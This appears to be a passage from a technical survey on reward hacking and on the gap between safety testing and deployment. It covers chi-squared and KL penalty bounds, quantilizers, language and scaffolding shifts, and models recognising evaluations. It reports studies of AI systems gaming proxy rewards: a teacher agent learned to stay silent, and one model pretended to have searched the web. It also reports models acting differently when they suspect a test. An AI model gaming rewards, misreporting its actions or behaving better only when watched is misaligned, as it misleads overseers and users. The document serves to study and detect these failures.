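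Averaging over the new policy's distribution d_π instead gives g̃ = r · g + e, where e is the new average of E. If e is large, the policy has gained proxy reward without gaining much true reward. Because E averages 0 under the reference, e equals Σ (d_π − d_ref) · E. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which limits a sum of products by the sizes of the two factors, then gives

e ≤ √(Σ d_ref · E²) · √(Σ (d_π − d_ref)² / d_ref) = √((1 − r²) · χ²).

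The second sum is the chi-squared divergence, χ². It equals the average density ratio d_π/d_ref under the new policy, minus one. A policy that keeps to half of the reference's distribution and visits everything there twice as often has a ratio of 2 and a divergence of 1. If it keeps to a fifth, the divergence is 4. Putting the limit on e into the equation for g̃ yields the guarantee:

g ≥ (g̃ − √((1 − r²) · χ²)) / r.

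Suppose r is 0.8 and the proxy gain is one standard deviation, so the square root of 1 − r² is 0.6. With a divergence of 1, the true gain is at least (1 − 0.6)/0.8 = 0.5. With a divergence of 4, the bound is (1 − 1.2)/0.8 = −0.25, so the true reward may have fallen even though the proxy gain is the same.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, derive a tighter bound by finding the worst true reward that fits the correlation:

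g ≥ r · g̃ − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − g̃²).

Here g̃² is the part of the divergence necessary to raise the proxy reward, and only the remaining divergence can cause harm.

| Divergence, χ² | Guaranteed true gain, first bound | Guaranteed true gain, tighter bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| 2.78 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | −0.25 | −0.24 |
| 2,500 | −36 | −29 |

Both bounds reach zero at the same divergence, whatever the values of r and g̃. The tighter bound therefore guarantees larger improvements, but it doesn't guarantee that any additional policies are improvements.

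The last row is closer to the motorway example. If human drivers spend one step in 10,000 stopped on the ramp and the new policy spends half its time there, the divergence is about 2,500. The proxy would have to rise by more than 30 standard deviations to guarantee any gain in true reward. If human drivers never stop on the ramp, d_ref is zero there, the divergence is infinite and neither bound applies. The true reward for stopping there then has no effect on the correlation, as with lava on Alice's training maps, and Liu and colleagues note that this reward can be arbitrarily low.

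Optimising the bound is safe within the states the reference visits. The reference's proxy gain and divergence are both zero, so its bound is zero, and the policy with the highest bound must have a bound of at least zero. That policy is therefore at least as good as the reference in true reward, provided the designers have the right r and measure the divergence correctly. But it may be no better. Laidlaw and colleagues construct cases in which no policy has a bound above zero, even though another policy would improve both rewards without leaving the reference's states.

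### Penalties on actions and penalties on states

To apply the bound, Laidlaw and colleagues train a policy to maximise

J(π, R̃) − λ · √χ², with λ = σ_R̃ · √(1 − r²).

The penalty can be weaker when the proxy is better. χ² can't be calculated directly in a large environment, so a second network, the discriminator, learns to tell the two policies' states and actions apart, and the density ratio is recovered from its output.

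Developers of language models more often penalise changes in the policy's choice of action in each state, usually measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average logarithm of the ratio between the new and old probabilities. This penalty is easy to compute, but small changes in action can add up to a large change in which states the system visits. For example, a system might start in a good state and leave it permanently for a bad one with probability 0.01 at each step. With γ = 0.99, it spends about 50 per cent of its discounted time in the good state. Doubling the probability of leaving to 0.02 reduces this to 34 per cent, although the KL divergence is only about 0.004 per step in the good state and zero in the bad one. With leaving probabilities of 0.001 and 0.002 and γ = 0.999, the shift in states is almost the same, but the divergence per step is ten times smaller.

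Laidlaw and colleagues use a construction of this kind to prove that no action penalty in a broad family can guarantee an improvement in true reward. For each penalty, there is a problem in which a policy raises the penalised proxy but earns less true reward than the reference policy.

They compared the two kinds of penalty in simulations. In the pandemic simulation, the policy sets the level of lockdown and the proxy leaves out the political cost of restrictions. In the glucose simulation, the policy gives insulin to a patient with type 1 diabetes. The true reward measures the risk to the patient's health, while the proxy prioritises the price of insulin. The table shows the median true reward over five training runs, where higher is better.

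| Policy | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Glucose (thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 |
| Proxy, χ² penalty on actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 |
| Proxy, χ² penalty on states and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 |
| Trained on the true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 |

Without a penalty, every policy did far worse than its reference. The penalties differed most clearly in the glucose results. A policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step stays close to the reference in its actions, but the patient's glucose drifts well outside the healthy range. The penalty on states and actions prevented this and achieved about 86 per cent of the improvement expected from training on the true reward. In traffic, the action penalty did nearly as well as this combined penalty. A penalty on states alone did worse in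 traffic (−2.18), but it did better than the combined penalty in the pandemic simulation (−10.68).

These figures are for the best penalty strength that Laidlaw and colleagues tried. Liu and colleagues point out that Laidlaw's team selected it by looking at the true reward, which designers can't do in practice. At a quarter of that strength, the traffic policy's true reward was −54.35 instead of −1.15.

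Liu and colleagues also found that some policies trained with this method still entered states and actions that the reference never visits. In theory the penalty there should be enormous, but the discriminator had received too few updates to detect them. Training it more thoroughly greatly reduced the time the policies spent there. Their own method, which maximises the tighter bound, gave better worst-case returns and similar true rewards, and they chose its r without using the true reward. However, their worst-case figures exclude runs that entered states and actions the reference never visits, and they report separately how common this was. They detected no such runs in the pandemic and glucose simulations, but caution that the discriminator may have missed some.

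### Fine-tuning a chatbot

The two kinds of penalty are the same for a chatbot that answers a single prompt. The prompt comes from a fixed dataset, so the chatbot's answer can't affect which state it faces, and the distribution changes only if its answers change. Laidlaw and colleagues expect the penalties to differ for agents that use tools or hold long conversations, because other people and programs then help determine the next state.

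Compared with a KL penalty, a chi-squared penalty much more strongly discourages a policy from concentrating on answers that the reference would almost never give. If an answer becomes a thousand times likelier than under the reference, the KL divergence weights it by the logarithm of that ratio, about 7, while the chi-squared divergence weights it by about 1,000.

The reference in the experiment was a language model with 1.4 billion parameters, fine-tuned on example answers. A reward model with 70 million parameters was the proxy, and one with 8 billion represented the true reward. The reference scored 16.37 on the larger reward model. Training without a penalty reduced the score to 9.16, while training with the best KL penalty gave 16.81 and the best chi-squared penalty gave 16.94.

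The medians are close, but the runs with the KL penalty varied more. Another language model preferred the answers of policies trained with the chi-squared penalty to the reference's in 52 to 54 per cent of cases across the five runs. With the KL penalty, the range was 12 to 54 per cent, because one run ended in reward hacking. Laidlaw and colleagues did not train a policy on the larger reward model for comparison, because they found that enough optimisation could exploit it as well.

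### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor's quantilizers (2016) limit the departure from a reference without estimating r. *New paper* (2015), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) announcement of Taylor's paper, gives the example of a system that has to make money on the stock market and doesn't take into account whether it causes a crash. A maximiser would choose the most profitable plan it could find. A quantilizer starts from a base distribution over plans, such as those human traders might make, and ranks the plans by the proxy. It keeps the top-ranked plans that together make up a fraction q of the base probability, then picks one at random in proportion to its base probability.

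No plan becomes more than 1/q times as likely as before. For any cost c that is never negative,

expected cost of the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) · expected cost of the base distribution.

This is the bound C · ε with C = 1/q, but the designers set C instead of estimating it. They also don't need to know what the harm is. If one human plan in a million causes a crash, each draw from a quantilizer with q = 0.01 causes one with probability at most 1 in 10,000.

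The chi-squared divergence of a quantilizer from its base is 1/q − 1, so the divergences of 1 and 4 in the earlier example correspond to keeping the best half and the best fifth. Suppose that proxy scores follow a bell curve under the base distribution and that r is 0.8. The first of the two bounds then gives these results:

| Share kept, q | Proxy gain | Guaranteed true gain | Limit on expected cost |
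|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0.80 | 0.25 | 2 times the base |
| 1/5 | 1.40 | 0.25 | 5 times the base |
| 1/10 | 1.75 | −0.06 | 10 times the base |
| 1/100 | 2.67 | −4.13 | 100 times the base |

Selecting harder keeps raising the proxy, but the divergence grows much faster, and selecting from the best tenth no longer guarantees an improvement. The limit on harm loosens more gradually, but it applies only to a single draw. A system that draws from the best tenth of actions at each of five steps can make a sequence 100,000 times as likely as it is under the base distribution, so a quantilizer must choose whole plans to keep that limit.

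*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilization to picking at random from a large heap of apples with one rotten apple in it, and raises several objections. Someone has to supply the trusted distribution, estimate its expected error and choose an acceptable level of risk. Making q smaller will seem to improve performance until the system fails, possibly without warning. There is also no particular reason to expect a quantilizer to remain one when it modifies itself or builds other agents.

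### What staying near the reference costs

All these methods give up some usefulness. If human experts would solve a problem one time in a million, a quantilizer needs a q of about one in a million to solve it nearly always, which lets the expected cost grow by a factor of a million. If the best course of action lies entirely in states that the reference never visits, the chi-squared guarantee gives no reason to choose it. In the pandemic simulation, the best penalised policy of any kind scored −10.24, while training on the true reward achieved −2.65.

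The reference's faults carry over too. If one base plan in ten does serious harm, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 gives no useful limit on harm, since all the plans it keeps could be harmful. A policy that avoids reward hacking in the sense defined above may be no better than its reference, which may be poor. More encouragingly, Laidlaw and colleagues prove that if the reference is within some distance of the best possible policy, a policy with a positive bound is closer still. Their glucose results also show that staying close to the reference doesn't always sacrifice much performance.

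A more serious objection is that the reference is usually a learned imitation of people the designers trust. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) accepts that penalties towards a reference limit what a system can achieve, and argues that they may also fail to keep it safe. In an unfamiliar situation, a careful imitator gives some probability to actions those people would never take, because its training data don't establish what they would do. An optimiser can pick out those actions with only a modest increase in KL divergence.

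The proof considers an ideal imitator that assigns a weight to every computable hypothesis about people's behaviour and gives simpler ones more weight. One hypothesis is that people act normally until some event that has never happened, and then pursue the proxy. Until the event occurs, this hypothesis makes the same predictions as the hypothesis that people always act normally, so more data can't lower its weight relative to that one. If describing the switch takes 20 extra bits, the relative weight is about one in a million, and a policy that follows the switching hypothesis has a KL divergence from the imitator of at most about 20 bits. This bound doesn't depend on how dangerous the resulting behaviour is. The imitator's support includes every action, so every density ratio is finite, even for actions to which the trusted people give zero probability.

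Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument on Mixtral, an open language model. An agent played a teacher, and its reward was the positive sentiment of a simulated student's replies. They limited its total KL divergence from the original model to 10 or 20 nats (units based on natural logarithms) over a whole conversation. The agents learned to say nothing, because an empty reply from the student counts as neutral and earns half the maximum reward. Starting the silence used up much of the permitted divergence, but continuing it added very little, since the original model assigns a high probability to continuing a pattern. A judge model rated the original teacher better in 85 per cent of comparisons with the 10-nat agents and 89 per cent with the 20-nat agents.

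A budget of 10 nats is loose enough to let the agent behave in a way that the reference would produce only once in about 22,000 conversations. A KL divergence of 10 nats also implies a chi-squared divergence of at least 22,000. With r at 0.8, the proxy would have to rise by about 89 standard deviations before the chi-squared bound guaranteed any improvement. A chi-squared limit would therefore have been much stricter, though it would still have measured distance from the imitator rather than from real teachers.

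Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious reference. It keeps a set of plausible hypotheses about the trusted people and gives each action the lowest probability that any hypothesis assigns. If the correct hypothesis is in the set, an action that the people would never take has zero probability, and a finite KL limit rules it out. These lowest probabilities may add up to less than one, in which case the system asks for help with the remaining probability. In theory, these requests become rare over time, but nobody knows how to compute such a reference efficiently, and Cohen and colleagues could not test it.

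Another approach is to make the reward itself more cautious. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) fine-tunes a proxy so that it no longer overrates the answers an optimiser would find. Removing the KL penalty made the policy much worse when it was trained on the ordinary proxy, but better when it was trained on the pessimistic one. The policy could then move further from its reference, but its safety depended on the new reward being low enough for bad answers that the reference would rarely or never produce.

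## Language models tested in one setting and used in another

Keeping a chatbot close to a reference model limits how much its answers can change, but not what people ask it. After testing, users rather than developers choose the prompts. For example, Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives results for Beam, an open-weight model that refuses or redirects 88.9 per cent of harmful requests and complies with 81.5 per cent of harmless ones, on average across conversation turns and categories of harm. Both figures are on-distribution criteria for one set of test conversations. They could change if users favoured other kinds of harmful request, wrote in other languages or reached the model through other software.

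### What differs between a test and real use

A language model's state includes the conversation so far, any standing instructions from the developer (the system prompt) and, for an agent, the output of its tools. It also includes details that a tester would consider irrelevant, such as a file name or a turn of phrase, and the model's behaviour can depend on them.

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways in which ordinary safety tests differ from real use. The tests may not cover all the situations in which a new model could misbehave. Testers often pick prompts because they are hard or have caused failures before, which is a sensible way to find faults but gives a distorted picture of how often they occur. Models also sometimes infer that they are being tested and act differently. Williams and most of the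 team work at OpenAI, which adds that many of its own tests already draw on real traffic. This makes the tests harder for models to recognise, but selecting the difficult prompts still distorts the measured failure rates.

Some tests leave out the model's own writing altogether. Razeghi (2026), in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, considers datasets that pair each prompt with fixed candidate answers. Let P be the distribution of prompts together with the answers the model would write, and Q the distribution of the same prompts together with the fixed answers. If the loss lies between 0 and L, Razeghi proves that

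|expected loss under P − expected loss under Q| ≤ 2L · TV(P, Q).

The total variation distance, TV, is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with nothing in common. Because the loss is never negative here, L · TV is enough for the bound. A model hardly ever reproduces a long answer from a dataset word for word, so TV is usually close to 1, and the bound then allows any difference. Applying the score to real use therefore requires the bridge assumption that a model that does well on other people's answers will also write good ones. In a longer conversation, each answer also becomes part of the next state, so a test on fixed answers never reaches the states that the model's own answers lead to.

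### A change of language

A test set in English gives zero probability to every prompt in Hindi, so no finite density ratio can extend its results to people who write in Hindi. In *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English*, Garg, Mitra and colleagues (2026) compared models' responses in English and in five Indian languages (Hindi, Bengali, Tamil, Telugu and Kannada). They gave four open models of 24 to 72 billion parameters 199 harmful and 200 harmless prompts in English, along with parallel versions in each of the other languages. They also varied a short note before each prompt, one version of which announced a safety test. Another language model labelled the 47,880 responses as refusals or not.

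The announcement raised refusal of harmful requests by 14.4 percentage points in the Indian languages and 10.6 in English, which brought the two rates level. Without it, the models refused about four points less often in the Indian languages than in English. A developer who measured refusal with an announced test would have missed this gap. Refusal also varied between models, and Gemma-3-27B refused more than 91 per cent of harmful requests in Telugu and Kannada even without the announcement. Native speakers checked only a small sample of the translations, and one reviewer of the Telugu labels agreed with them much less often than reviewers of the other languages did.

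A safety measure can also have opposite effects in two languages. In *Alignment as Iatrogenesis*, Fukui (2026) ran 1,584 simulations in which ten copies of a language model played residents of a closed facility. Over 15 turns, an authority figure increasingly pressured them to accept coercion, some of it sexual. Fukui varied the share of copies instructed to refuse harmful demands and protect vulnerable people. He scored each simulation on an index of collective pathology. To calculate it, he put three measures on a common scale, then added the share of remarks marked as private thoughts to the share with sexual content and subtracted the share with protective content.

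In the first 150 runs, increasing the number of instructed agents lowered the index by 1.84 standard deviations in English but raised it by 0.77 in Japanese. A further 1,174 runs covered 16 languages. The instruction lowered the index in eight and raised it or had no effect in the other eight. When Fukui repeated the experiment with three families of models, the benefit in English appeared in all three, but the reversal in Japanese did not.

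The index is a crude measure of harm. Fukui detected sexual and protective content by counting keywords, so an agent can raise the index by naming a sexual demand in order to object to it, or by voicing its doubts in private thoughts. The paper is also inconsistent about whether the instruction was in English in every condition or translated into each language. If it stayed in English, the Japanese runs mixed two languages, unlike the English runs. The experiment is therefore better evidence that an instruction's effect varies with language than that safety instructions do harm in Japanese. Even the weaker conclusion makes an English result weak evidence about the other fifteen languages.

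### A change of surrounding software

Few users deal with a bare model. Developers surround it with a system prompt, memory, search, tools and an interface, known together as scaffolding. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, write the behaviour of a deployed system as

B = f(M, S, C),

where M is the model, S the scaffolding and C the context, including who uses the system and who oversees it. They imagine two clinics with the same model. One passes a question about a drug interaction straight to it and returns the first answer. The other has software that makes the model ask about medical history, current medicines and allergies before it recommends anything. A test of M alone can't distinguish the two systems, although they behave differently.

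The scaffolding determines what goes into the model's input, so the same policy faces a different distribution of states in each clinic. The context can also change the loss. A wrong answer does less harm where a pharmacist checks it than where a patient acts on it alone, so the same answer in the same state can have a different loss in different settings. The density-ratio bound relies on the loss being the same in both.

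Vishwarupe and colleagues had two outside coders rate 16 well-known benchmarks on eight features of interaction with users. None scored whether a model helps people check its answers, for example by stating its assumptions and doubts. One gave partial credit for letting users steer how the model reaches an answer, and the rest gave none. Vishwarupe and colleagues drew the features largely from research on human–computer interaction, and they accept that a list drawn from other traditions would lead to a different audit.

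They then tested three models under four kinds of scaffolding, with 60 transcripts per model. Coders who didn't know which scaffolding was in use rated support for checking on a scale from 0 to 2. A prompt that explicitly asked for such support raised Claude Opus 4.7's score from 0.42 to the maximum of 2.00. GPT-4o scored 0.33 under every kind of scaffolding, and Llama 4 Scout did best as a plain chatbot. These differences may partly reflect how well each model follows that instruction, and the test didn't measure harm. Still, developers couldn't measure the effect of scaffolding once and correct every model's benchmark results by the same amount, because the correction here would have been large for one model and zero for another.

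Vishwarupe and colleagues also address the objection that only tests of bare models are cheap enough to repeat and compare between laboratories. They agree that comparison matters, and propose testing all models under the same few kinds of scaffolding. This would cover more states, but a company whose software resembles none of these scaffolds would still need its own tests.

### How well models recognise tests

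Testers can vary language and software on purpose. A difference between testing and use that the model can detect is harder to deal with, because the model's behaviour may depend on it if testers fail to remove it. Researchers call the ability to tell testing from use "evaluation awareness".

The usual way to measure whether a model can tell tests from real use is to show it transcripts of both and ask which is which. Its answers give each transcript a score, and AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarises how well the scores separate the two groups. AUROC equals the probability that a randomly chosen test transcript scores higher than a randomly chosen real one, with ties counting as half. Suppose two test transcripts score 1.0 and 0.6, and two real ones score 0.6 and 0.2. The test transcript scores higher in three of the four possible pairs and ties in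 the fourth, so AUROC is 3.5/4, or 0.875. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Asking about tests may make a model suspect a test everywhere, but if this raises all the scores equally, AUROC doesn't change because the order of the scores stays the same.

For *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) assembled 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real chats and coding sessions. Twelve models acted as judges, each answering up to five yes-or-no questions about a transcript, such as whether its main purpose was to get something done or to assess the model. The score was the share of answers that pointed to a test. AUROC ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. Among each company's models, the newest had the highest AUROC. Li and colleagues picked the best set of questions for each judge, because a fixed set could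 lower AUROC by up to 0.08.

Li and colleagues also found a bias in how researchers assemble the real transcripts, which often come from several models. In a separate experiment, six models each judged real coding sessions from all six. Which model wrote a transcript explained 11.25 per cent of the variation in scores, when ideally it would explain none. Every judge rated Claude Opus 4.5's sessions the least test-like. Judges showed little preference for their own family's transcripts, so they were mostly responding to a style of writing. A benchmark whose real transcripts all come from one model can therefore make tests look easier or harder to recognise than they are. They recommend using real transcripts from the judge's own family, or a statistical correction where there aren't enough. The AUROC range above does not include that correction.

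Models may also recognise a test by its format. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) measured how well 37 open models could tell tests from real use. The best reached an AUROC of 0.714 on ordinary transcripts. When the researchers varied format and purpose independently, so that some real requests looked like benchmark questions and some test questions looked casual, the best score fell to 0.622. One model dropped from 0.676 to 0.508, which is near chance. It had learned to recognise exam questions, which is less worrying than recognising tests in general because testers can change the format.

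Asking a model directly whether it is being tested sets an upper limit on what it would notice unprompted, provided that it answers honestly. Researchers therefore also look for unprompted remarks about being tested, but this method can miss a good deal. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of six open models. The classifiers separated test prompts from real ones with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer of every model. Yet at least 93.9 per cent of each model's responses contained no sign of suspicion, and the internal signal barely predicted which responses did. The signal may partly reflect differences in style between the two sets of prompts, but the absence of such remarks is clearly weak evidence that a model can't tell test prompts from real ones.

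### Tasks that give a test away

More realistic simulations remove some of these clues. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models would undermine safety research while working as assistants in an AI company. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute built a close imitation of Claude Code, a programming tool, and used it to run ordinary tasks from their own work. Most models did no better than chance at telling a simulated session from a real one when shown both, and the best was right 62 per cent of the time.

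The same software did not stop models from distinguishing the safety scenarios from real sessions, and their reasoning often mentioned that the situation was unusually sensitive and high-stakes. Souly and colleagues separate clues in the environment, such as implausible tool output, from clues in the task itself. They suggest that clues in the task may be unavoidable, because many of the dangers they test for arise only in work that models probably don't yet do. They add that if models later do such work for real, the task will arouse the same suspicion there, so the test will still be representative. This holds as long as nothing else in the real setting reveals that it isn't a test.

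Souly and colleagues found no sabotage by any of the four models. A pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test in 17.1 per cent of cases when it could reason first, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 36.3 per cent. The researchers note that a model might misbehave only when highly confident of not being caught, so the absence of sabotage in these scenarios is not evidence about every state in which a model could commit it.

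Developers now discuss models' awareness of being tested in system cards, the reports they publish with new models. According to Li and colleagues, Anthropic's April 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.7 includes an experiment as well as a count of the model's remarks about being tested. Anthropic altered the internal signals linked to awareness of testing, and safety-relevant behaviour changed as a result. Heidari and colleagues report that, in a 2026 Anthropic card, an outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on a model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often that the evaluator considered its own results unreliable.

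### Acting on the recognition

A model that recognises a test may still behave as it would elsewhere. To measure any difference, researchers have to change what the model believes about its situation while keeping the task the same. Garg and colleagues do this in steps, using notes. The table gives the change in refusal rates, in percentage points, compared with no note.

| Note before the prompt | Harmful requests | Harmless requests |
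|---|---|---|
| The service logs responses to improve quality | +2.5 | +0.4 |
| An AI safety team reviews logged responses | +7.1 | +1.8 |
| A configuration tag marks a safety test | +9.0 | +3.0 |
| A sentence announces a scored safety test | +13.8 | +3.9 |

The effect is large, grows with the strength of the hint, and appeared in all four models. But it comes from telling models about a test, which they may treat as a request for caution. Real tests are seldom announced, so the effect could be much smaller when a model has to recognise a test by itself.

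Nayan and colleagues compared several framings of 200 harmful requests in 35 open models. Telling the models that a grader would assess the response lowered average compliance from 18.0 to 13.2 per cent. Telling them that the situation was real lowered it slightly more, to 12.2 per cent. The models therefore complied less often whenever the prompt suggested that the answer mattered, not only when it mentioned a grader. Some complied more often when the prompt described the situation as hypothetical. The increase was 30.1 percentage points in one mid-sized model, although the average over all 35 hardly changed.

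*Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) cites experiments in which models took fewer covert actions when they reasoned explicitly about being tested, and removing that reasoning could increase such actions. Schoen and Nitishinskaya, of Apollo Research and OpenAI, write that awareness of testing has already influenced the results of alignment evaluations. By contrast, Garg and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Sheshadri and colleagues in which only five of 25 models had a compliance gap above 1 per cent. They also cite Knecht and colleagues (2026), who found that remarks about being tested had little effect on behaviour.

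Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what the researchers compared. An explicit announcement has a larger effect than a clue the model must notice. The average effect across many models can be close to zero even when a few change a great deal, which matters to someone about to release one of those few. Results also depend on the scoring method. When Nayan and colleagues detected refusals by keywords, only one of 140 combinations of model and framing showed a significant effect. When they used a language model as the judge, 21 did. A model that already refuses nearly everything, like Gemma in Telugu, has little room to change.

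A model's skill at recognising tests is also a poor guide to how recognising them affects its behaviour. Nayan and colleagues compared their measures of recognition, behaviour and internal signals across models, and only one of 15 correlations was significant. A model's AUROC for recognising tests therefore doesn't show whether its test results will hold in use. Settling that would require comparing the model's behaviour in tests and in real use, although a theorem about models that respond to signs of testing limits what any finite set of tests can certify.

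### Tests made from real conversations

Williams and colleagues make that comparison using a method they call deployment simulation. Before OpenAI releases a model, they take recent conversations with its predecessor, cut each one off after a randomly chosen user message, and have the new model write the next reply. An automated grader checks the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The share of replies showing each kind is used to forecast how often it will occur after release, and the same grader later checks the forecast against real traffic. The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. All came from users who had allowed OpenAI to use their data, with names and other identifying details removed automatically.

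These tests were much harder to recognise. Williams and colleagues checked whether a separate copy of GPT-5.2, shown the tested copy's transcript, classified it as a test. They also measured how often the tested copy's reasoning mentioned a test of its alignment, and how often it considered how somebody would oversee or grade its work.

| Conversations | Classified as a test | Mentions an alignment test | Considers oversight |
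|---|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Traditional tests | 98.9–100% | 1.20–26.80% (alignment tests only) | 0.84–76.0% |
| Deployment simulation | Within 2.6 times real use | Within 2.6 times real use | Within 2.6 times real use |

A hypothetical model might misbehave in 1 per cent of the conversations it takes to be real and never in those it takes to be tests. If it recognised 99 per cent of traditional tests, it would misbehave in 0.01 per cent of them. In real use, where it would wrongly suspect a test about 5 per cent of the time, the rate would be 0.95 per cent, or 95 times higher. This matches the earlier bound C · ε, because conversations that seem real are 95 times more common in use than in the tests. In a simulation that the model took for a test at most 14 per cent of the time, the measured rate would be at least 0.86 per cent, close to the rate in real use.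 No known model behaves exactly this way, but the calculation gives the largest gap between tests and use that recognition could cause at these rates.

The awareness figures come from GPT-5.2 continuing conversations it had begun itself, so they may not apply to a new model, which has to continue an older model's conversations. When Li and colleagues had models rewrite up to the last nine messages of other models' conversations, the bias from the original writer remained. A new model might therefore notice that the earlier replies in a simulation are not its own.

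The simulations gave useful but imprecise forecasts. When the frequency of a kind of misbehaviour changed by at least half between releases, they predicted the direction correctly in 84 per cent of cases. For the kinds that OpenAI also had an older test for, which used deliberately difficult prompts, the simulations were right 92 per cent of the time and the older test 54 per cent. For GPT-5.4, however, the simulation was no more accurate overall than assuming that rates would stay the same as the previous model's. It had an advantage only where rates changed, where it beat that assumption for eight of 11 kinds of misbehaviour.

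The worst forecast was for how often the model used the web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for the answer. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real figure was 35.2. To find the cause, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 continue its own conversations in the simulated setting. This ruled out mismatched conversations as a source of error, so any remaining error had to come from the software. Most of the largest errors remained. With a perfect copy of the real software, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The change in what users asked between these two releases therefore caused less forecast error than the mismatch between the simulated and real software.

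The software is harder to copy for agents, because an agent's next state depends on files, websites and other systems that have since changed. Running an untested model on the live systems would risk the harm that the test is meant to predict. For coding agents inside OpenAI, Williams and colleagues instead had another language model generate the tool output, with access to the original session, the code as it stood at the time and records of similar tool calls. Before the simulator had all these aids, a judge mistook the simulated session for the real one in 11.6 per cent of pairs. With them, the rate rose to 49.5 per cent, about what guessing would produce.

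Outside researchers have no access to private conversations, so Williams and colleagues also made forecasts from WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. The average forecast was off by a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. For ordinary chat, even a distribution several years old gave a fair idea of which problems were common.

Testing on real conversations makes the test prompts more like the prompts in use and removes many of the clues that a model could use to recognize a test. It does little about failures too rare to appear in the sample, and the study's sample left out business customers, programmers who connect to the model directly and conversations with attached files. Because each simulation adds only one reply, it doesn't cover the states that the reply would lead to or capture drift over long use. Early trials with several turns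 brought no clear improvement, but they used only ordinary conversations with similar models.

New abilities are the hardest case. Williams and colleagues warn that their results are not evidence of robustness when a model gains new tools or powers, because old conversations may contain no occasion to use them. Most of the high-stakes work in the AI Security Institute's scenarios involves such abilities. Before release, a developer can test this work only by writing scenarios, which are the kind of test that models recognise most easily.

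## What a finite set of tests can certify

A developer who simulates deployment still checks only finitely many conversations. How much these checks prove about the rest depends on what the developer can assume about the system. Under strong assumptions, a short test can certify a robot in infinitely many environments. Without such assumptions, a system can pass any number of tests and still fail in every situation the tests leave out.

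### A driver's test for robots

Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2021), in *Value Alignment Verification*, looked for the equivalent of a driver's test, a short list of questions that a person can put to any robot and that only an aligned one will pass. Their standard of alignment is not an average. Let V*_R(s) be the highest expected total reward that any policy can earn from state s onwards under the person's reward R, and let V^π_R(s) be what the robot's policy π earns from there. The robot is ε-value aligned in an environment if

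V*_R(s) − V^π_R(s) ≤ ε for every state s,

and exactly aligned if ε is zero. The soda-can robot that always waits fails this standard if it has a disastrous rule for a low battery, even though its battery never runs low.

Brown and colleagues make two main assumptions. The first is that the person's reward and the robot's reward are both weighted sums of the same k known features, such as types of terrain. The second is that the robot is rational, meaning it takes only actions that are optimal under its own reward. The length of the test then depends on what the tester may ask about.

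| What the tester can ask about | Questions for exact verification |
|---|---|
| The robot's reward weights | 1 |
| Its reward in chosen states | At most k |
| Its estimates of future reward | At most k(d + 1), if an action can lead to at most d different states |
| Its preferences between pairs of routes | Few, growing with the logarithm of the precision required |
| Its actions, one sample at a time | No finite number is enough |

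Alice's two routes in Lavaland, one with four dirt cells and a lava cell and the other with seven dirt cells, show how a question about preferences works. A robot with weights w_dirt and w_lava prefers the detour if

7 · w_dirt > 4 · w_dirt + w_lava.

A robot with Alice's written weights, −1 for dirt and 0 for lava, doesn't satisfy this inequality, so it fails the test. The complete test has one such inequality for each pair of a best action and a worse one in every state, except those that follow from the others. Brown and colleagues needed only two questions for their own lava gridworld. One checks that the robot prefers going to the goal to visiting additional ordinary cells, and the other checks that it prefers a longer route around lava to crossing it.

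The inequalities are strict so that an indifferent robot fails the test. If a robot's reward is zero everywhere, every policy is optimal for it, including the worst one.

### Two environments that stand for infinitely many

In a second result, the tester can also build the test environments. Rewards range from 0 in the worst state to 1 in the best. In every other state, the robot can stay where it is or take a gamble, which leads to the best state with probability α and to the worst state otherwise. If a patch of dirt is worth 0.7 to the person, the tester sets α there to 0.65 in the first environment, where the robot should stay, and to 0.75 in the second, where it should gamble. A rational robot that does both must value dirt between 0.65 and 0.75.

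The same pair of choices in every state bounds the robot's whole reward function. If the robot's reward function differs from the person's by at most t in each state, the robot's loss from any starting state is at most 2t / (1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. This bound holds whatever actions are available and whatever their effects, so tests in two environments are enough to certify the robot for every environment with the same states and reward.

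γ can vary between environments under the theorem, but the limit on the robot's loss varies with it. With t at 0.05, the robot can lose at most 1 out of a possible 10 when γ is 0.9, and 10 out of a possible 100 when γ is 0.99, so the tester has to know the largest γ to guarantee a fixed ε. A single "query" in the proof is the robot's complete policy for an environment, so with a million states the tester has to examine about two million choices. The tester doesn't have to check every layout, but the test has to include every state, so the result doesn't cover lava if the tester never thought of it.

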